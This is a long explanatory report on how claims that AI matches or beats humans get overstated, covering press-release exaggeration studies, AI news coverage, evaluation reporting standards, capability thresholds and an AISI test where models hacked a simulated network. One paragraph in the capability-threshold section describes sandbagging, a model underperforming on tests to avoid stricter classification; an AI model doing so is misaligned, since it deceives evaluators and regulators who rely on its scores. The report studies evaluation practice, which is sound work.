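Each change looks like ordinary shortening, but together they turn a result about one cheap model into a claim about every AI system, including those the study didn't test. That broader claim would also conflict with existing evidence, since o1 had already outperformed two senior doctors at suggesting diagnoses from emergency records.

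Several small handicaps can combine into a large one. If a test handicaps a model in nine ways, and each cuts the remaining score by a tenth, the model ends up with 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what it could have scored. Gringras and Salahshoor sketch a more extreme case for a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. They estimate that nine handicaps, including an older model and no tools, would reduce this to 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine reductions are estimates and the other three also involve a change of model version. The calculation also assumes that the handicaps are independent, but a good harness can partly make up for a weaker model.

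One valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a person working with an AI is therefore enough to show that such a pair can prove it, but a failed test shows only that a particular system failed under particular conditions. To support the claim that AI cannot do something, researchers would need to test the best systems available and make a serious effort to elicit their full capabilities. Readers would also need to check when the tests were run.

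## How does a cautious result become an overstated headline?

In health research, most overstated news stories follow a press release that already overstates the paper. AI results often reach the public through fewer intermediaries, because the company that built a system may also run the test, write the paper and announce the score.

### Health news follows the press release

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper in giving readers direct advice, drawing causal claims from a correlation, or applying results from animals or cells to people. For example,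 if a paper reports that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, "might increase cancer risk" is a stronger claim, and "increases cancer risk" is stronger still.

| Type of exaggeration | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated when the release did | Stories that exaggerated when the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
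| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Claims about people from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds that a story exaggerated a causal claim were 81 to 19, or about 4.3, when the release did, and 18 to 82, or about 0.22, when it didn't. Dividing 4.3 by 0.22 gives an odds ratio of about 20, but exaggeration was only 4.5 times as likely, since 81% is 4.5 times 18%. For non-human studies, the odds ratio is 56, but exaggeration was about nine times as likely.

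Newsrooms also added exaggerations, but less often. Multiplying the percentages by the number of stories in each group suggests that an exaggerated press release preceded about 71% of the stories with exaggerated causal claims, about 76% of those with exaggerated advice, and about 86% of those that exaggerated non-human studies.

These figures can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might independently make the same mistake about a paper on wine and cancer, and their texts would match even if the reporter had never seen the release. Sumner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because other research shows that press releases are the main source of science news.

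The study also missed any exaggeration in the papers themselves, because it used them as the standard. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, a review of 62 studies, found many inconsistencies between abstracts and full texts. None of the 62 studies had an available protocol, so readers could not check which analyses the researchers had planned in advance.

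Two follow-ups by overlapping teams largely confirmed the pattern. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*. These exaggerated less often than the university releases (21% of the time for causal claims), but the news again tended to exaggerate when they did. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original study with 348 university releases from 2014 and 2015. The link between exaggeration in releases and in news held for causal claims and non-human studies but disappeared for advice. The researchers suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was at fault, because it included a press officer's sensible warning not to eat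 too much chocolate if the paper didn't contain that warning.

### Does caution cost coverage?

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage. The British researchers found no statistically significant evidence that exaggeration works. Across the three studies, exaggerated releases got more coverage in seven of eight comparisons, typically by 7 to 12 percentage points, but the samples were too small to distinguish such differences from chance. The exception was exaggerated advice in journal releases, which was associated with less coverage. A Dutch study of 129 releases, cited by Bratton and colleagues, found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

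*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on caveats. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, with words such as "may" for correlations. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press officers could reject any suggestion. The team then analyzed 2,257 news items without knowing which group each release had been in.

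The suggestions had small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they had not. The whole gain came from releases that got both changes. Caveats about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had suggested one and in 10% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason for the small effects is that press officers were already writing more cautiously, so the groups ended up with similar releases.

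The differences were much larger when the researchers ignored the groups and compared what the releases said. A caveat appeared in 20% of the stories when the release contained one and in fewer than 1% when it did not. This comparison is no longer randomized, so other differences between the releases might contribute. But few reporters would add such a specific caveat unprompted, so most of the caveats very probably came from the releases.

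Caution in press releases did not measurably reduce news coverage. In the randomized comparison, 53% of releases made the news when the researchers had suggested a caveat and 56% when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Releases that actually contained a caveat made the news more often than those that did not (66% against 52%), but this may be because press officers took more care over newsworthy studies.

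Press offices also seem able to change. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of releases about observational studies had explicit caveats about causality. During the trial, more than 30% of the drafts had them before the researchers suggested anything. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a wider improvement after the 2014 study.

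### Does the press hype AI?

Early research on AI news found that industry set much of the agenda. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. Nielsen's later review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, adds that 33% of the unique sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

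The institute that published the study misreported that figure in its press release, which was about uncritical reporting. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* states that 33% of *articles* were based on industry sources. One article can quote several sources, so this is not equivalent to the study's figure.

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) compiled *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* by looking for errors in more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. The pitfalls include comparing AI with human skills as if both worked under the same conditions, reusing phrases from publicity material, and giving accuracy figures without explaining them. In their blog post *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, they criticize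 a 2019 CNN article headlined "AI may be as effective as medical specialists at diagnosing disease". The study behind it had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices, which an expert quoted near the end of the article called the real message. The checklist shows what kinds of mistakes journalists make, but not how common they are, because Kapoor and Narayanan did not report drawing a random sample.

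More recent studies found the press more cautious. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Benefits dominated in 46% and drawbacks in 37%. Grandiose language was rare and usually appeared in one or two sentences linked to people from the industry. Complaints that AI had fallen short of what was promised were more common.

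An article's tone depended heavily on whom the reporter quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% were mainly positive. The share fell to 46% when articles also quoted other sources, and to 12% when they quoted no one with a stake. Sources may influence reporters, but the choice of story also determines the sources, since a reporter writing about a new product will call the company, while one investigating its harms will call someone else.

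Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative, so much of the negativity about AI reflects how negative the region's press is in general. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that also disputes the idea that journalists systematically hyped AI. The study found that they more often presented AI as inevitable, with an uncertain outcome.

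A negative article can still exaggerate. A reader who fears for lawyers' jobs because GPT-4 reportedly beat 90% of bar candidates has accepted the same wrong percentile as a reader who celebrates it. These content analyses measured tone, themes and sources. They did not check articles against test results, the way Sumner and colleagues checked health news against papers, so they don't show how often articles exaggerate human-level claims.

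### Six ways a claim grows

The first overstatement is often in a paper's title. Microsoft's 2015 image-recognition paper had "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its subtitle and the qualifications in the body. People who see the paper in a search result or a social media post read only the title. News headlines have a similar problem. Adams and colleagues note that a sub-editor usually writes the headline instead of the reporter, so the headline writer is one step further from the press release.

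Publicity can also turn a test score into a claim about ability. After ConceptNet took a verbal IQ test, the university's release called it "about as smart as the average 4-year-old". Headlines encourage this by describing software as a person. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduced a measure of such language, found more of it in news headlines than in research abstracts, even when the comparison included only papers that the news had cited. Typical headline verbs included "beat" and "fool". However, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, a study of 18,032 articles from 15 outlets, found that language attributing a humanlike mind to AI was present but not dominant, and depended more on the outlet than on the region.

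The comparison group is easy to drop because a sentence still makes sense without it. The draft by Katz's team gave GPT-4's bar exam percentile in a footnote. OpenAI's abstract then reported it as "the top 10% of test takers", without specifying which test takers.

Reporters have little time to check the claims made at a product launch. The numbers in OpenAI's Astra announcement were still changing a day later. Marisa Porto, who studies local news at the University of North Carolina, says in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that newsrooms can't keep up with the releases and rarely go back to ask whether a product worked. By the time anyone could answer, they have "moved on to the next new thing". But lack of time was not always the obstacle, since Astra's lower score was public at launch.

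Developers have access to their models before release, so they can publicize results before reporters can test them. When OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score, the public could not use the model, and Epoch AI's much lower result came four months later. During those months, reporters could quote OpenAI's figure or ignore it, but they could not rerun the test. Giving journalists a draft announcement in advance, as OpenAI did with Astra, lets them find experts to comment, but they need access to the model to test the claims.

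Finally, some sites reprint press releases. A reprint looks like independent confirmation but adds no evidence, and it may not change when the original does, as with Phys.org's copy of the Eugene Goostman release.

### How quickly did someone object?

The table lists the first known public objection to the main overstatement in each of four well-known claims, whether or not the people who made the claim accepted the objection.

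| First claim | First public correction | Time between them | Who corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test (June 2014) | The 30% pass mark was only Turing's forecast (June 2014) | Days | Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London |
| ConceptNet 4 was about as smart as a four-year-old (July 2013) | Its strengths were those one would expect of a computer, and comparing machines with people by age is unhelpful (2013) | Less than six months | Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University |
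| GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam (March 2023) | The comparison group was unusually weak (May 2023) | About two months | Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT |
| GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) | Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (September 2026) | Same day | The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test |

The delays seem to depend on how much work the critic had to do. Shanahan needed only Turing's paper, and the foundation had run the tests itself. Martínez had to trace the percentile's source and estimate unpublished figures. An early objection also didn't mean that the people responsible had issued a correction. ConceptNet's own researchers did not explicitly deny the claim until two years after the release.

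All four corrections came from people outside the institution that made the claim, and none came first from a newsroom. But four famous cases can't establish a typical delay, especially since the table could not include claims that nobody checked.

Quick corrections didn't stop the claims from spreading. The Next Web still repeated OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol, and the BBC used the four-year-old comparison in a headline two years after Brundage's reply. Reporters receive claims by email but have to look for corrections.

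### Who is responsible?

Sumner and colleagues hold scientists mostly responsible for exaggerated health press releases, because university press officers usually draft releases with them and don't publish without their approval. They trace the underlying problem to competition and self-promotion among universities, and to the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time. Exaggeration is less common in journals' releases, which fits the idea that universities' self-promotion matters, since journals often involve the authors less. But journals and universities also publicize different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

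This division between scientists and press officers applies less well to AI companies. OpenAI built GPT-4, wrote the technical report and announced the result, so no separate press office could have moved the percentile from a footnote to the abstract. OpenAI also had a product to sell, which gave it a stronger reason than most scientists have to choose the flattering number.

Newsrooms also shape how AI claims are presented. Vicsek and colleagues looked at articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product. Drawbacks dominated in 38% of these articles in The New York Times but only 7% in The Wall Street Journal. The samples were small, but they show that reporters can be critical even when all their sources have a stake in the product. News organizations can also benefit from hype. *AI hype in journalism* (2026) reports that people at the Associated Press relabeled existing automation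 projects as "AI", an example of how newsrooms use the term to win funding and legitimacy.

In all four cases in the table, the university or company that announced the result had already overstated it in its own text, so it bears the main responsibility for the original claim. Journalists are more responsible for how long the claims lasted, because they kept repeating them after corrections were available. Fear of losing coverage is a weak excuse for a university, given the trial's results, and a weaker one for OpenAI, because reporters would have covered Astra's launch even if the company had put 62.7% next to 99.9%.

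## Which reporting rules would make a human-level claim checkable?

Readers can check a human-level claim if they can find out which system was tested, which people it was compared with, and how certain the result is. Several groups have written standards that would require researchers and companies to report these facts. The standards largely agree on what to report, but few are binding, and companies often leave out much of the required information.

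### Describing the people

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines. They concluded that the usual methods lack the rigor and documentation needed to measure how far models differ from people, even though developers often call their models "super-human". They also wrote a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

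Common faults include small samples, tests that researchers shortened for human participants to save money, and claims that a model is "above human average" that don't specify which humans. Researchers usually publish the human score but not the conditions under which they measured it, as Kang and colleagues found for visual tests.

A more detailed standard covers *model reports*, the documents that companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The criteria cover the threat, the test and its marking, the elicitation, the model's results, the baseline and the interpretation. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting its minimum. These are the main requirements for a human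 baseline:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Their results | A summary score | The uncertainty, and any important differences between their test and the model's |
| The conditions | The time allowed and resources such as internet access | How the researchers motivated them, and how long they spent on a typical question |

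The conditions under which experts are tested matter because people, like models, can score below their ability. Rushed or poorly paid experts would set a low baseline, making the model look more dangerous than it is. A company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. One acceptable reason is that earlier models already score far above experts.

All of this has to appear in the model report itself, even if someone has published it elsewhere. For example, Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of other Gemini models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human expert scores from other publications. Gemini had outscored the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues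 noted that one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison was not entirely equal.

### Describing the system and the test

A company that changes a published test must report the change. In OpenAI's report on o3, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology labs. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this task.

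For academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, which they wrote in response to the outdated tests they had found. Three items form a core, and they suggest that journals reject papers that lack any of them:

1. The exact model version, as the provider names it.
2. The "capability frame", meaning whether the paper is about the best AI available, AI in ordinary use or one class of model. A paper that tests only a small, cheap model can't claim to describe the best.
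3. Whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

The checklist's core takes about two sentences in a typical paper, but it omits some important facts, including the test date, which is one of the other ten items. A version name can't supply that date, because people keep using old models for years. A separate specification for the same checklist instead makes the version and the date the grounds for rejection. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules.

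The core also leaves out the harness, so its items would be identical for the two runs of GPT-6 Astra that scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3. For a human-level claim, the core should include both the date and the harness.

Naming the model version helps only if the provider keeps that version unchanged, because nobody can repeat the original test if the company replaces the model under the same name. *Silent Updates* (2026) includes a scorecard for this, with questions such as whether customers can choose an exact version that will not change without notice and whether the provider announces changes in behavior.

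### Publishing more than an average

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues called on researchers to publish results for each test question instead of only an average. An average can hide the mistakes that matter most, such as GPT-4's badly wrong answers about torts on the bar exam.

Question-by-question results also allow better statistics. NIST, the US standards agency, tested 22 models on three popular benchmarks and used a statistical model to estimate how hard each question was and how accurate each AI model would be on similar questions. Most readers care about accuracy on similar questions, but it is less certain than accuracy on the questions the model answered. In its announcement, NIST warned that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different meanings of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

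A company can publish question-by-question results without publishing the questions. For each question, it could list an identifier, the topic, and the marks that the model and the people received. Readers could then compare the model and the people on the same questions, which is more precise than comparing two averages.

### What the standards bodies cover

Government bodies have also issued guidance. The UK AI Safety Institute published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out voluntary practices, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document for automated evaluations.

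The NAAIMES document excludes tests of AI agents, though many of its practices apply to them. It also does not cover how to interpret results, which is where many human-level claims go wrong. An evaluator could follow it, get a sound score and still report that score as "beats human experts". *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers interpretation more fully. Its checklist includes a definition of the ability the test is supposed to measure, the limits of the test's validity and an explanation of how to interpret the scores.

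*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes principles for developers, government agencies, outside testers and independent researchers. It notes that these groups have different disclosure habits because their roles and interests differ.

### Rules for press offices and newsrooms

Newsrooms already have guidance for science stories that would have prevented some of these errors. In 2012, the Science Media Centre, a British organization that connects scientists with journalists, drew up ten guidelines. They include stating a story's source, ideally with a link, specifying the size and nature of the study, and avoiding headlines that mislead readers about the story's content. Kapoor and Narayanan's list of pitfalls adds errors specific to AI, such as giving an accuracy figure without explaining it.

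Applied to human-level claims, this guidance and the research standards suggest five rules:

1. **Name the model and its settings.** OpenAI's table put Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score next to those of models with a different harness.
2. **Name the comparison group.** "Humans" meant one doctoral student in the 2015 image-recognition headlines.
3. **Give the uncertainty.** At a minimum, state the number of people and test items, since "33% of judges" sounds more solid than "10 of 30 judges".
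4. **Link the paper.** Readers of UC San Diego's release could then discover that only some of the models had been told to play a character.
5. **Say who ran the test and who paid for it.** Babylon Health chose the questions on which its own chatbot "beat" doctors.

Press offices should put these facts in the release, because reporters are unlikely to add them. In the British trial of health press releases, caveats rarely reached the news unless the release contained them, and including them did not measurably reduce coverage.

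### Rewriting the bar exam claim

OpenAI's original claim was that GPT-4 scored in "the top 10% of test takers" on a simulated bar exam. A version that follows the five rules might read:

A preliminary version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 297 out of 400 on past bar exam questions, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, according to [a study](#) by four researchers. Two of them were from Casetext, which sells a legal assistant based on GPT-4. An [outside researcher](#) estimates that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of first-time candidates. That figure could range from roughly 50% to 70% if the study's unofficial essay marks were slightly too high or too low.

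| Phrase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "A preliminary version of OpenAI's GPT-4" | Identifies the system and warns that the public version may differ |
| "297 out of 400 on past bar exam questions" | Gives the score and makes clear that GPT-4 did not sit an official exam |
| "enough to pass in every state that uses the exam" | Gives a result that doesn't depend on how other candidates did |
| "two of them from Casetext" | Discloses a commercial interest |
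| "An outside researcher estimates" | Separates the estimated rank from the score, and shows that someone else calculated it |
| "first-time candidates" | Names the comparison group, which moves GPT-4 from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd |
| "roughly 50% to 70%" | Gives a range and the main reason for it |
| The two links | Let readers check both studies |

If the written marks were nine points too high or too low out of 200, which is about a quarter of a mark on each six-mark answer, the score would fall between 288 and 306. On the bell curve behind Martínez's estimate, that range runs from about the 50th to the 70th percentile. Nobody has measured the real marking error, so a news story should present the range as an illustration.

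The two sentences still leave out the prompts and the fact that GPT-4 received each written question in parts, which readers can find in the study. A headline has much less room, but Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* was already accurate. The problem was adding a percentile without naming the group it referred to.

### Do reporting rules work?

Medicine has used reporting rules for decades, and many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials published in medical journals?* (2012), Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 measures than reports in other journals, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Many reports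 in both groups still lacked important information. Journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors, so the checklist may explain only part of the difference.

AI companies have had less pressure to comply. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the editions measured different things. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only 9 were unchanged. The researchers deliberately made several indicators stricter and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

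Some of the decline was real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The two averages can't show how much of the 18-point drop came from companies disclosing less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria in the text but not in the headline, which therefore lacks an important qualification, as headlines about many AI results do.

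The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is better evidence about what works, because the 100 indicators stayed the same. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and the companies revealed new information on about 17 indicators on average. Direct requests and public scores evidently got some companies to disclose more, but the effect depended on their cooperation. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, and in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company said it was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

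In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Good scores help sell a model, as Wan and colleagues point out, but the details needed to check those scores do not.

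Reed and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from the spring of 2025. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met it partly or fully. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of the elicitation. On any single test, the most complete reports met about half of the criteria that applied, and Gemini's met at most 5 of 19. Much of what STREAM requires is practical, because at least one company was already doing it. The reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed anything.

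Rules are more likely to work if somebody can refuse a report that breaks them. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject such papers and that funders attach conditions to grants. Neither measure would affect a company that publishes results on its own website, so pressure there would have to come from regulators, customers or reporters.

### Cost, secrecy, hazards and box-ticking

Most of the required facts take little effort to report because the testers already know them. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Recruiting experts for a baseline is a larger expense. In their invented example, 15 experts work up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. That would be a serious expense for a university group, but it is less than the $26,100 that the ARC Prize Foundation's run of Astra cost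 at maximum effort with the standard harness. STREAM lets testers omit a baseline if they explain why it was not feasible.

Prompts and harnesses can be commercially valuable, and companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason not to discuss their training data. Under STREAM, a company can give sensitive details to an independent third party, which then confirms publicly that the testing was sound. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, though IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and may have less to lose. A company can state how many experts took the test, how long they had and how much their scores varied without revealing anything about how it built the model.

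A report on an AI bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend removing dangerous details from published examples. Their sample question hides the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps but still shows how difficult the task is. A government AI institute could check the full version, but readers would have to trust the institute, and it would need the time and expertise to examine the evidence.

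McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if its tests and conclusions are badly flawed, because the standard covers only the reporting. They tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key.

Despite this limit, full reporting makes a bad test easier to expose. Other researchers could challenge Microsoft's claim to have matched human translators because Microsoft had published its translations.

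## What do safety decisions need that a headline leaves out?

A headline usually reports one score from one set-up. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most anyone could get it to do, and how hard the testers tried to find out. Full disclosure of the testing does not guarantee that the results show the most the model could do, because testers can accurately describe a half-hearted attempt.

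### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must take stated safety measures. OpenAI sets its thresholds in a policy called the Preparedness Framework, whose top level is "Critical". OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

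This definition covers what a model can do at its best, because people who get hold of a model can try many prompts and tools, and retry when it fails. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), even though a headline could fairly have said that the model usually failed.

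Companies also have to act before they are certain. While OpenAI was still measuring GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI's definition of Critical does not mention human performance, but some other thresholds do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one of Anthropic's thresholds applies if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

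The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on "high-impact capabilities". The 2024 text defines these as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other models rather than with people. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

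Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), who work for the European Commission, expect benchmarks to be fundamental to this classification. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, also reviews about 110 studies of what is wrong with benchmarks. One problem is *sandbagging*, in which a model is programmed to underperform on a test. A low score could help keep such a model out of the stricter category, so a regulator needs evidence of how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, as well as the score.

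### A worked decision

Suppose a company's policy requires extra safeguards unless tests rule out that a model matches experts at a dangerous skill. Experts solve 24 of 40 test tasks. The model solves 18 in a basic setup, and 28 after the testers give it better tools and more time.

| Who took the test | Tasks solved | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 24 of 40 | 60% | 45–74% |
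| Model, plain set-up | 18 of 40 | 45% | 31–60% |
| Model, better elicitation | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |

"AI scores below expert level" is a fair headline for the plain run, because the model solved fewer tasks than the experts. But the company can't use that run to rule out expert-level ability. Its interval just reaches the experts' 60%, and the same model outscored them with better elicitation.

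The better run doesn't prove that the model outperforms experts, because that run's interval also includes 60%. A reporter who wants to write "AI beats experts" needs stronger evidence than the company needs to apply its safeguards.

A larger test in the plain set-up would have been more misleading. If the model had solved 180 of 400 tasks, the interval would have run from 40% to 50%, and the company could have confidently but wrongly ruled out expert level. The interval accounts for luck in the choice of tasks but not for a poor set-up. Testers also can never be sure they have found the best set-up, since a user may find a better one after release.

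### Which mistake costs more?

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability. Unnecessary safeguards cost *C*, and going without necessary ones costs *H*. The company should apply the safeguards if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If going without necessary safeguards is 20 times as bad as applying unnecessary ones, the company should apply safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model has the ability is above 1/21, or about 5%. Safeguards can therefore be justified even if the company thinks the model very probably lacks the ability.

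Overstating an ability can do harm too. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI reserves the version of that model with fewer cybersecurity refusals for a small group of approved users. If the danger were exaggerated, many legitimate defenders would be losing help needlessly. Repeated false alarms could also lead people to ignore a real danger.

A hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic model needs to know how the model typically performs on the hospital's own patients, which the model's best laboratory run doesn't show. The hospital may harm patients if it believes an inflated score, or go on missing diagnoses that the model would have caught if it believes an understated one.

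### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in 12 of 12 runs. The Wilson interval for its success rate starts at 76%. GPT-6 Astra did the same in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped.

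The conditions affect what these results mean:

| Condition | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | The runs measured the models' ability, which ordinary users of the public version can't fully reach |
| AISI had not planted a way in, as it had in earlier tests | The models had to find their own, so success is stronger evidence |
| No security team was watching the network | The models might have been caught on a real one |
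| A set-up error gave the models extra internal access at the start | They began more like intruders who already had a foothold |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | There were fewer ways in, but also less to search |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results are relevant to the part of the Critical definition about planning and carrying out a new attack from a general goal. Switching off the safeguards was appropriate here because the rating is supposed to determine which safeguards a model needs. A separate test is needed to establish whether those safeguards work.

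The set-up error and the missing security team weaken the evidence that the models could break into a real company. AISI had said that its earlier simulated networks lacked active defenders, and Zero Energy still has none, though it does have automated security controls. These gaps matter a great deal for proving that the models are dangerous, but they give OpenAI no reason to rule that out, and AISI described the result as "a floor, not a ceiling".

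The news site The Next Web covered the test under the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Five hours was the time of the fastest of the 12 runs. Constantin (2026) reports in the article that the median time was 15.4 hours, almost three times as long, and that the median cost was $168, compared with $50 for the fastest run. Constantin also mentions near the top that the safeguards were off. That condition is also in the short abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

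Thesis9 points out that AISI spent five months building and securing the network. Some coverage compared the model's five hours with those five months of human work. To compare the model with people, AISI would need times from human experts attacking the same network.

A different test could have produced a much less alarming headline about GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes testing the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "elite" ones. The headline "AI fails every elite hacking challenge" would have been accurate but a poor guide to whether the model had reached the Critical level, since a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to reach it.

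### Time horizons

Hours also cause confusion in a better-known measure, the *time horizon*, which METR uses to summarize what a model can do. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

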